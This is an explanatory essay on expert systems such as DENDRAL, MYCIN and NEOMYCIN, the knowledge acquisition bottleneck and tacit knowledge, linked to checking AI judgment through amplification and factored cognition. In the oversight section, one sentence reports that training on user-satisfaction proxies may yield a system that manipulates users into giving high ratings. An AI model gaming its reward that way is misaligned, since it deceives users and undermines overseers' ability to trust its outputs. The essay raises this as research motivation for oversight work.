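# Expert Systems, the Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck and the Cyc Project: Attempts to Write Human Judgment Down as Rules

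## What an expert system is, and how it bears on checking AI judgment

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one field by applying rules and facts that its builders took from human experts. AI researchers began writing such programs in the 1960s, and companies adopted them in the 1980s. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, set out to write down common sense in a similar way. Expert systems and Cyc both belong to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as statements and reasons over them in explicit steps. Most current AI systems come from a rival tradition, connectionism, which trains networks of artificial neurons on examples. A trained network stores its knowledge in a huge array of numbers that nobody wrote, and people can't read those numbers as reasons.

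People who have to check the judgments of trained networks often want the reasons in writing. Expert systems were a long and expensive attempt to write down expert judgment, so their record is evidence about how much of it can be written down.

### The parts

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's builders, requires an expert system to give answers as good as an expert's, work in a way that people can understand, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily.

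An expert system's main parts are a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts, and an inference engine, the program that applies them to a case and draws conclusions. Most of the rules are conditionals (if A and B hold, conclude C), and few are certain. The MYCIN chapter explains this with a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm that will eventually open the safe, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that may fail but usually takes far less time. Physicians have to rely largely on heuristics because medicine has few procedures that guarantee the right answer in time to help.

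Keeping knowledge separate from the program that uses it makes the knowledge easier to reuse. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give the example of payroll software. An ordinary payroll program contains a lot of tax knowledge, but it is written as instructions for one job, so a programmer would have to recode it to get tax advice. If the tax rules were in an explicit knowledge base, a user could also ask hypothetical questions, such as how the tax would change with two more deductions.

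A knowledge engineer questions the experts and writes what they say in the system's formal language. On the MYCIN builders' model, engineers help experts build a system that later advises a separate group of people. Those users need to see why the system gave the advice it did, and the explanation facility shows them. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, lists the questions the facility should handle: how the program reached a decision, why it required a piece of information, and why it failed to reach some other conclusion. To answer them, the facility needs a description of how the inference engine picks and rejects rules, and a full record of the consultation. MYCIN kept that record as a tree of goals, noting for each rule whether it succeeded and, if it failed, why.

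### Four rules for a car that will not start

A set of university lecture slides, *Strong Method Problem Solving*, has an example small enough to work by hand. Its rules, in slightly different words, are these. (An engine "turns over" when the starter motor can spin it, whether or not it then runs.)

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fuel is reaching the engine, and the engine turns over | the fault is the spark plugs |
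| 2 | the engine does not turn over, and the lights stay off | the fault is the battery or its cables |
| 3 | the engine does not turn over, and the lights come on | the fault is the starter motor |
| 4 | there is fuel in the tank, and fuel in the carburetor | fuel is reaching the engine |

An inference engine can run rules forward, from facts to conclusions. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back through the rules to the facts that would establish it.

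Here the goal is to find the fault. Rule 1 offers a conclusion about the fault, so the program takes up its first condition, that fuel is reaching the engine. Rule 4 concludes exactly that, and its two conditions become the new goals. No rule concludes anything about fuel in the tank, so the program has to put the question to the user, who answers yes, and yes again for the carburetor. Rule 4 succeeds. The program goes back to rule 1 and its remaining condition, finds no rule that would settle whether the engine turns over, and prints that question as well. A third yes completes rule 1. The record then looks like this:

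```
goal: find the fault
  try rule 1
    goal: fuel is reaching the engine
      try rule 4
        fuel in the tank         yes (from the user)
        fuel in the carburetor   yes (from the user)
      rule 4 succeeds
    the engine turns over        yes (from the user)
  rule 1 succeeds
conclusion: the spark plugs
```

A user who typed WHY at the third question would see rule 1, with its first condition established and its second still open. Typing HOW about the fuel would bring up rule 4 and a note that the user had supplied both of its facts.

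This trace lists the steps that produced the answer, rather than a justification composed afterwards, but it does not show whether the rules are good. According to the MYCIN chapter, Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of tablets of if-then rules by about 650 BC, some of them medical. One rule says that a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will prevail over his adversary. A program could apply that rule correctly and print a flawless trace. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, credits expert systems with sound conclusions because they apply their rules consistently, where a human expert may err, but this holds only if the rules are sound.

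### Coverage and brittleness

If the tank is empty, rule 4 fails, which makes rule 1 fail. The engine still turns over, so rules 2 and 3 fail too, and the program stops without a diagnosis. It also gives no diagnosis for any fuel-injected car whose engine turns over, because the car has no carburetor and the truthful answer to the second question is no.

Coverage is the share of a system's cases that its knowledge base has the knowledge to handle. It depends on the cases as much as on the rules, so these four rules would cover a larger share of cases in a 1970 garage than in one today. Coverage is also lower than the share of cases in which the program prints an answer. For example, a weak battery may light the lamps dimly but be unable to spin the engine. If the user correctly reports that the lights come on, rule 3 gives the starter motor as the fault, and the printout looks just like one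 for a correct diagnosis.

Brittleness is this sudden failure, often without warning, on cases just outside those the rules cover. The lecture slides list it as a disadvantage of rule-based systems, along with the fact that heuristic rules do not capture how their subject works. A program with a model of the engine could reason from first principles when no rule fits, but someone would first have to build the model, and the slides list its complexity as a disadvantage.

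A mechanic would also notice things that no rule mentions, such as that the car has stood in a field for a year. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that AI systems traditionally had trouble working out which knowledge is relevant to a problem, and argues that science suits them partly because its problems are restricted in scope. The slides contain similar advice, that an expert system should be built for a well-structured field that needs no common sense.

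### What experts can and cannot say

Another item in that advice is that cooperative and articulate experts should exist, because someone has to supply the rules. Elicitation is the work of drawing those rules out by interviewing experts, going through worked cases or observing the experts. Builders of expert systems began to speak of a knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that what a system can do is limited by getting knowledge out of experts and into the system, rather than by reasoning with that knowledge.

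One explanation for the bottleneck predates most expert systems. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) made the idea widely familiar. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the cyclist, who keeps his balance but may have no idea, or a wrong one, of how he does it. Polanyi then extends the point to expert judgment. Medical students can learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but the knowledge is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside, and a doctor's diagnostic ability keeps growing with practice. His clearest case is recognizing faces. British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs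 hesitated when he was shown photographs of a suspected accomplice, but recognized the man when he saw a film of him walking.

An expert who gives a mistaken account of how they judge would be a worse problem for a knowledge engineer than one who can give no account. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McLeary in which subjects saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. Polanyi says that such studies cover a narrow part of the subject, and recognizing nonsense syllables is very different from practicing medicine. Still, the experiment shows that a person can discriminate reliably and be wrong about how they do it.

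Polanyi's own account does not make rule-writing hopeless, because knowledge can be more or less tacit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and a person who attends to these particulars replaces tacit knowing, to that extent, with explicit inference. But the analysis leaves out the knack of putting the parts together. Polanyi also makes a stronger claim, that every explicit statement depends on a tacit skill of applying it to the world. The car rules give this claim some small support. All their conditions ultimately depend on something a user has to recognize, and "the lights come on" turned out to need more judgment than the rule provided for.

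### The oversight problem

Oversight means people checking and correcting what an AI system does, including work they could not do themselves. An expert system is designed so that its trace shows the steps that led to its verdict. A trained model gives the checker a verdict without a derivation. A language model will write out reasons on request, but nothing guarantees that those reasons are the steps that led to the verdict. Hila argues that language models pass on information reliably without any reflective grasp of why it is true, and that people who settle for reliable answers will gradually stop understanding the grounds for them. This is a philosophical argument, and Hila does not measure whether people lose their understanding.

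The difficulty begins in training, which requires a measure of how well the model is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that measure can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a human can label an image. But no single person can judge a model's output well on economic policy or the design of a transit system, and waiting ten years to see how the transit system fares is too slow. For such tasks, developers tend to train on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, which may produce a system that manipulates users into giving high ratings.

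Their proposal, iterated amplification, builds the missing signal out of smaller judgments. Call the person H and the model X. Given a question Q, H picks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. After k rounds, H reads the subanswers and writes the answer A. The paper calls the combination of H and several copies of X Amplify^H(X). X then trains on the pairs (Q, A), learning to produce in one step what took H and the copies several. At the start X answers at random, so H works without useful help. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, and X trains on those. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how he chooses subquestions and combines subanswers.

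To compare two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness divides further into capacity, delays and which groups of riders each design serves badly. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and the hope is that X learns those too.

The research organization Ought named the general idea factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* describes breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and motivates this with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of himself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can call on 100 more, two levels of delegation produce 10,101 stints, or more than 2,500 hours of work, and no participant needs to see the whole. The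 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer contrasts supervising the steps of a system's reasoning with supervising only its final results.

Amplification closely resembles backward chaining, since both split a goal into subgoals until each is small enough to settle directly. But a knowledge engineer has to write the splits in advance, for all cases, whereas H chooses them as he goes and may never be able to say why. Amplification therefore requires people to make less of their knowledge explicit than an expert system does. It still assumes that a hard judgment has parts that a person can pick out and put back together, and Polanyi expected problems with that assumption.

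The 2018 experiments did not test that assumption. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-coded program in place of H. Learning the decompositions took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to that program, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. This is evidence that the scheme is efficient, but they state that the experiments shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Training also discards the decomposition, and the model may end up solving the problem as a whole, using its own heuristics. People can check the steps that produced the training signal, but the trained model may reach its answers another way.

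### Four questions

The same questions apply to an expert system and to a judgment that someone has broken into steps.

The practical way to test whether an expert's knowledge can be stated at all is to see whether someone without the skill, following only the written version, reaches the same verdicts as the expert. The expert's assurance that the rules are right is weaker evidence, because people can be very wrong about which clues they rely on.

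A count of the labor needed to state the judgment should include the expert's hours as well as the engineer's, and should separate writing the rules from maintaining them. A garage that relied on the four rules would have had to revise them when carburetors went out of use.

To estimate fairly what share of cases an expert system covers, evaluators need to test it on cases its builders did not pick. They also need to count confident wrong answers as failures, along with the cases where the system gives no answer.

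Checking a program's stated reasons is useful only if those reasons justify its judgment. Scott and colleagues say that printing the rules is enough of an explanation if the rules adequately show why the program acted. Under rule 1, the program diagnoses a spark plug problem when the engine has fuel and turns over. The justification, which the rule leaves out, is that a gasoline engine also needs a spark, so a missing spark is the likely cause if the engine has fuel and turns. A mechanic can supply that reasoning while reading the trace and might go on to suspect the ignition coil, but a reader who knows nothing about engines can confirm only that the program applied rule 1.

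## DENDRAL and MYCIN: taking rules from experts by interview, 1965–1980

Work on DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of organic molecules, began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg built it with the university's mass spectrometry laboratory. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample's molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. The chemist usually knows the molecule's formula, but the formula may allow a huge number of arrangements of the atoms. The chemist has to find the arrangement that would produce the recorded masses.

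The chemists' knowledge went into DENDRAL as rules about how molecules break. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives their general form: if a molecule contains a certain arrangement of atoms, then a certain bond breaks with probability P. The program works in three stages. The planning stage finds patterns in the data that point to a known substructure and treats that substructure as one large atom, which leaves fewer pieces to arrange. The generating stage lists every legal arrangement that fits the constraints, without repeats. The testing stage uses the breakage rules to predict each candidate's spectrum, then ranks the candidates by how well the predictions match the real data.

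A little extra knowledge could rule out many more candidate structures. For one amine with 20 carbon atoms, the mass spectrometry rules alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. After the builders added a simple theory for interpreting a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct one remained. Feigenbaum reports dozens of similar results.

Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily on the power or generality of its reasoning method. They had argued in 1971 that the same is true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. DENDRAL's record is fairly good evidence for the claim. It used the same three stages for every molecule, but when it worked from instrument data it rivaled experts only on the few families of molecules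 for which chemists had supplied specialist rules. The stage that generated candidate structures fits the claim less well. Given only constraints and no instrument data, it outperformed human chemists because it used a combinatorial algorithm, not supplied by any chemist, that provably finds every structure meeting the constraints.

The builders also learned that how they stored knowledge affected how fast they could add to it. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN builders' history of their project, recalls that the earliest DENDRAL kept the atomic weight of carbon inside a program function, which returned 12 when called with the letter C. Adding a new element or isotope meant editing the function. Memory was so limited that the builders included only the facts they expected to need, and new test cases kept exposing missing ones. Moving such facts into tables made additions trivial.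 Around 1967 chemical knowledge was accumulating so fast that the program risked becoming too rigid to change. Feigenbaum says the group's long commitment to rules came from its successful attempt to prevent this.

### How a rule got into MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe wrote the first version of MYCIN for his doctorate, working with infectious disease specialists at Stanford's medical school. The program started with bacterial infections of the blood, and the group later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these diseases before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN's rules draw uncertain conclusions from partial evidence. Rule 85, slightly reworded, is typical:

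```
IF    the culture came from the blood, and
      the organism is Gram-negative, and
      the organism is rod-shaped, and
      the patient is a compromised host
THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that
      the organism is Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

"Gram-negative" describes how the bacterium reacts to a standard laboratory stain, and a compromised host is a patient with weak defenses against infection. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which expresses the expert's confidence in the rule. The rule does not include the medical reason for the link.

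Like Polanyi, Feigenbaum held that experts cannot state much of what they know, but he was confident that someone else could extract this knowledge by analyzing how the expert handles many very specific problems. For MYCIN this meant going through patients' cases. The builders supplemented what the specialists said with published case series and hundreds of records from three hospitals.

Before anyone could write a rule, the engineer and the expert had to name the relevant concepts and agree on how they were related. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this the hardest part, partly because an expert talks to a novice in a simplified vocabulary that is probably inadequate for solving hard problems. Once they had this framework, they accumulated rules fairly quickly, then began a long period of testing and refinement.

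Typing in a rule was easy by then. In one example from the 1974 program, the user writes in near-English that if an organism is a Gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered the body through the gut, then it is probably a Bacteroides. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then translates the rule into its internal code and back into English for the user to approve. The new English version has five conditions instead of four, because the program stores the stain and the shape separately, and it replaces the "probably" in the conclusion with "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)".

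After that came a cycle with six steps:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that they still come out right.
4. If they don't, the engineer discusses the problem with the expert and they start again.
5. The expert tries new cases until something goes wrong.
6. They stop when a substantial number of new cases cause no problems, and otherwise return to the first step.

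The builders thought the slowness of this cycle was one of the key problems in making an expert system, and wrote tools to shorten it. One ran a library of test cases overnight and recorded every change in the advice. Another kept statistics on how often each rule succeeded. A few of the rules that never succeeded had errors in their conditions. Others covered very unusual circumstances that the test cases did not include, and the builders kept them because much of the expertise lay in such rules. Some rules succeeded every time, occasionally on patients they should not have applied to.

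Two of the project's starting assumptions were partly wrong. The builders had expected rules to be independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the rest, and without considering how the program combines them. In practice, some experts needed to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to put a number on a new rule in isolation. It was easier to say that one piece of evidence was stronger than a second and weaker than a third. Experts also sometimes had to understand how a new rule would affect the whole solution.

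### Adding up uncertain evidence

Several rules may support the same conclusion. If one gives it certainty a and another gives it certainty b, both positive, MYCIN combines them as

CF = a + b(1 − a)

The second rule closes a fraction b of the gap between the first rule's certainty and 1, so the combined certainty can approach 1 but never pass it. Suppose rule 85 applies to a patient and gives Pseudomonas a certainty of 0.6. Rule 37 applies to Gram-negative rods that can grow with or without oxygen, in patients who did not catch the infection in hospital. It mainly concludes that the organism belongs to a different group of bacteria, but it also gives Pseudomonas 0.1. If rule 37 also applies to the patient, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, which is also 0.64.

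The formula treats the rules as separate evidence. These two overlap, since both depend on the stain and shape of the organism, and the formula does not allow for that. The resulting error can be large. Ten rules worth 0.1 each combine to about 0.65, more than rule 85 gives by itself, which is reasonable if they rest on ten different findings but wrong if they all rest on the same one. So somebody writing a weak rule does need to know what else is in the knowledge base, which is another reason to doubt that rules are independent.

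Feigenbaum called the scheme ad hoc but defended it. He thought it mattered more that experts and users found inexact reasoning natural and easy to understand than that it was formal and rigorous.

### TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, a doctoral student in the group, wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to let an expert correct MYCIN with less help from an engineer. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis begins by explaining that people often assembled knowledge bases by hand, which could take several person-years, and that the experts who had the knowledge often knew nothing about programming.

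A session begins with a consultation whose result the expert rejects. TEIRESIAS leads the expert back through the reasoning to the point where it went wrong. The expert then changes the faulty rule or adds a missing one, and the program reruns the consultation to see whether the diagnosis is now acceptable. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) describes one such session, in which an expert notices that MYCIN has misidentified the organisms, uses the explanation facility to find the source of the error, and supplies a new rule.

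To find the error, the expert may need to see why a rule did not apply, as well as why others did. In one of Feigenbaum's examples, a user asks why the program did not consider streptococcus. The printed answer names the rule that could have identified streptococcus and explains that the program never tried it because one condition requires a round organism, and this one was already known not to be round. An expert who thinks streptococcus belongs on the list can then check that condition and the finding about the organism's shape.

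TEIRESIAS also gave some help with writing the new rule. It used rule models, which are summaries of what existing rules on the same subject usually look like, and which it derived from the knowledge base. If most rules that identify a type of organism mention certain findings, TEIRESIAS can use that pattern to suggest what a new rule may lack. This is useful for catching an omission in a familiar kind of rule, but less so where the knowledge base has nothing similar. TEIRESIAS could also store rules about the use of other rules. One was a recommendation, for a compromised host, to try the rules that mention Pseudomonas before those that mention Klebsiella, another bacterium.

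The MYCIN group considered the experiment highly successful because it showed that debugging a specific case is a good way to focus an expert's attention. But the specialists who worked with the group never used the complete program routinely. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence that experts would maintain a knowledge base this way on their own.

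### Ten cases of meningitis

Feigenbaum reports that in an early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections, a majority of the expert judges rated the program's decisions the same as their own or equally good in 90 percent of cases. But the judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a second test to hide the source of the advice from the judges.

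A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. At least one case had to be viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous. Yu and colleagues summarized each patient's pre-treatment condition and gave the same summaries to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The human participants could consult any books and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

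Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. These came in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, they first wrote their own recommendation, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each specialist for each of the ten cases.

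| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
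| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first among the ten prescribers, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. The differences among the ten were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best faculty member, who was only two ratings behind. MYCIN seems to have performed at the level of the Stanford specialists, three of whom had the publications to qualify as evaluators themselves.

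The evaluators often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why the winning score was only 65 percent. In one case of bacterial meningitis, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. In all three cases where a majority did not approve MYCIN's recommendation, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many evaluators wanted a broader drug or a combination. No prescriber could have satisfied everyone, and a system built from one group's rules will follow that group's opinions where experts disagree.

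The count of uncovered organisms is a more objective measure, because it uses the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. In the tuberculosis case, five of the nine sets of human prescriptions included no effective drug, while MYCIN's included one. Yu and colleagues attribute this sort of success to thoroughness, since the program checks for a rare disease every time once it is in the rules. A subtle clue in this case was a week of headache before admission. Like MYCIN, the patients' real doctors never missed an organism, but they did it by prescribing two or three drugs in eight cases, when one drug or none would have been enough in six of them.

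Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample, which they chose because each evaluator had to judge 100 prescriptions. The test also relied on written summaries, for which someone with the bedside skill that Polanyi described had already examined the patients, noticed the relevant signs and put them into words. MYCIN had no part in making these findings, so the test shows only that its rules could match specialists in choosing drugs from recorded findings.

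### Why MYCIN stayed out of the wards

MYCIN never went into routine use on hospital wards. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it was running in a research setting and needed further evaluation before clinical use. Feigenbaum wrote the next year that the group was preparing it for a clinical evaluation. In 1979 Yu and colleagues were still calling for studies in a clinical environment, and said they did not know whether practicing doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost, or what the legal implications were.

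Practical problems were probably a bigger obstacle to using MYCIN than the quality of its advice, at least for meningitis. A doctor had to enter the patient's data in a consultation with the program, which covered only a few kinds of infection, so a ward would have needed other advice for most of its patients. Feigenbaum's list of difficulties for the whole field includes inadequate hardware and the lack of suitably sized packages of hardware and software to send to users. Nobody tried MYCIN on a ward, so it is unclear which of these problems mattered most.

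### The name and the rate

The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" came out of the same group. *Knowledge Engineering* says the DENDRAL team saw the problem in its early years, and cites a 1970 paper by Buchanan and others. In his 1977 paper Feigenbaum wrote that acquiring domain knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building practical programs of this kind. He gave it as a reason for META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred breakage rules from known spectra instead of from interviews. Later writers usually credit the term to this paper or to *Building Expert Systems* (1983), edited by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat, who began Cyc the following year. In that book the MYCIN group defined knowledge acquisition as the transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise from some source to a program.

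The best figures for how quickly rules could be extracted come from PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Engineers and one lung specialist extracted 55 rules from 100 cases. Feigenbaum says this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. That is at least one rule per expert hour and nearly three per engineer-week. At 40 hours a week, the engineers worked roughly 16 hours for every hour the expert did, so most of the labor went into turning what the expert said into rules that worked.

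On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the evaluators defined a match. No medical textbook contained the 55 rules, so this agreement supports Feigenbaum's belief that careful work can make private knowledge explicit. But PUFF was a favorable case, because its inputs were instrument measurements and items from the patient's record, and its engineers saved a great deal of work by reusing MYCIN's inference engine and replacing the infectious disease rules.

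Interviews get a lot out of each case. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum recalled that the lung work produced about 400 rules from some 215 cases. Another participant, Peter Friedland, pointed out that 215 cases with only labels would not have been enough. Each of these cases came with the doctor's explanation of the diagnosis, whereas a program that learns from labeled pictures may need 100,000. Feigenbaum compared the doctor's packaged expertise to a gold bar and the pictures to gold dust.

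The builders' idea of the bottleneck changed as they worked on it. In the early DENDRAL, it included the difficulty of editing program functions. Separating knowledge from the program removed much of that difficulty, but the MYCIN group found that this simplified acquisition less than they had hoped, because they still had to decide what the rules should say. They also found it easier to build tools for knowledge engineers than for experts. In 1984 they wrote that they had underestimated both the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base and how much an expert needs to understand about the whole system to contribute to it.

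## Rules that worked without containing their reasons, 1979–1990

MYCIN's rules had matched specialists on meningitis, so they looked like good material for teaching. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975 as a doctoral student, wrote GUIDON, a program that used the rules to tutor medical students, and had it running by early 1979. A student worked through a patient's case by asking for data and proposing diagnoses, and GUIDON compared each proposal with MYCIN's conclusion from the same data.

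GUIDON had about 200 rules for conducting a lesson, which Clancey kept separate from the medical rules. Clancey (1986) reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that he replaced the medical knowledge base with one for structural engineering and had a working engineering tutor after about an hour of changes, so the teaching rules were not the source of GUIDON's difficulties.

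In a GUIDON lesson about a 34-year-old patient, a student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria, although MYCIN had a rule linking Neisseria with ages 15 to 55. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. Clancey thought the student's hypothesis was reasonable.

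GUIDON could not simply accept every fact that appears in a relevant rule, because the conditions in a rule do different jobs. Here is MYCIN's rule about alcoholism, slightly reworded:

```
IF    the infection is meningitis, and
      there is only circumstantial evidence, and
      the meningitis is bacterial, and
      the patient is over 17, and
      the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  there is evidence that the organism is
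      Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

Only the last condition is a medical reason to suspect these organisms. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The conditions about meningitis and bacteria make the program settle general questions before specific ones, so their order amounts to a plan for diagnosis. The condition about circumstantial evidence is needed because a companion rule gives alcoholism less weight once the laboratory has seen an organism. *NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, reports that the same principle was built into 40 pairs of rules but stated in none of them. The knowledge base also lacked the fact that diplococcus is a bacterium.

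A user who typed WHY would see which conditions the program had already established and which were still open, but not that only one of them was medical evidence. The certainty factors were ambiguous too. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his article "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", Clancey (1983) concludes that the number on a causal rule generally combines how strongly the evidence points to a cause with how much it matters to consider that cause when choosing drugs. A reader cannot recover either judgment from a value such as 0.3.

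### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's doubts had started with a much shorter rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. In Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why it was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. His later paper fills in the missing steps:

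```
a young child takes tetracycline
  -> the drug chelates in the growing bones
  -> the teeth discolor
  -> this is an undesirable change to the body
  -> don't give tetracycline
```

Tetracycline chelates calcium, meaning that it binds the metal ion at two or more points. Growing bones and teeth take up large amounts of calcium, so the drug becomes part of the tooth and stains it permanently. The age limit exists because the crowns of the permanent teeth, apart from the wisdom teeth, have mostly finished hardening by about age eight, and taking the drug later has little effect on them.

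Clancey notes that asking why tetracycline binds calcium soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Explanations have no natural stopping point, but in practice people stop when they reach something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth.

That last step is a value judgment, however, and doesn't follow from chelation alone. Someone decided that stained teeth are worth avoiding, which makes sense when another drug will work. If tetracycline is the only drug that can save a four-year-old, the doctor should prescribe it. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can break it deliberately and tell the parents what to expect, but a program that has only the rule will withhold the drug. The builders could add an exception for this case, but they would have to think of it first.

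Clancey's other example is an unexpected outbreak of Coccidioides, a fungus that can cause meningitis. The fungus lives in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley, and doctors normally suspect it in people who have been there. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area. A doctor who understands how it reaches people can make sense of cases in patients who never visited the Valley, but a rule that depends on travel gives the wrong answer.

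Other MYCIN drug rules had similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe mention one that recommends carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but omits the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious Pseudomonas infections. They say the builders designed such rules largely for efficiency, and that a novice may need the omitted mechanism to understand the decision.

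### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. For the tetracycline rule they are roughly as follows.

| Kind | What it covers | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | when to bring up a rule, and in what order to pursue questions | think about reasons against a drug when choosing treatment |
| Structure | the categories that organize the rules | age is one of several facts about a patient that can rule out a drug |
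| Support | why the rule is correct | chelation, and people's dislike of stained teeth |

Causal rules need a real explanation, but other rules need little or no support. "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant" needs none, and a rule that classifies an organism by its laboratory properties needs only the statement that the class has those properties.

Clancey considered writing the causal steps into the rules and found that this would often not work. A doctor can't usually confirm each step by which an organism entered the body and traveled to the brain, and very often infers the route from the diagnosis. Experienced doctors go straight from observations to likely causes, and use causal reasoning to explain a strange symptom or to check that a diagnosis is coherent. The efficient rule and its justification are therefore different pieces of knowledge, and a system that needs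 both has to store each of them.

NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Reed Letsinger built from MYCIN's rules, mainly added strategy and structure. It had an explicit tree of diseases and general rules for searching the tree, none of which mentioned medical terms. One rule was that when two candidate diseases differed in some feature, such as their location or how fast they develop, the program should ask a question that would tell them apart. MYCIN had no comparable plan at this level. It tried the rules for a goal in the order its builders had entered them, so it might ask about drinking, then about a hospital infection, a throat infection and an ear infection, before returning to the organism that the drinking question was about.

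Much of NEOMYCIN's strategy came from Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger recorded his classes, in which students examined other students who played the patients. Beckett would interrupt with advice that applied to any disease, such as asking a few general questions before narrowing the possibilities. The best student followed the procedure Beckett described, which is some evidence that the advice was usable. But Beckett was very good at putting general principles into words, and Clancey does not claim that doctors consciously go through such statements as they reason.

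Analyzing the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. Clancey remarks that a doctor new to MYCIN would find it hard to change one of its larger rules, a table that converts the protein level in spinal fluid into evidence about the type of meningitis. When he asked an expert to explain the table, the expert gave him a simple principle. An infection around the brain stimulates the production of protein, and slower or more severe infections produce more, so low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis.

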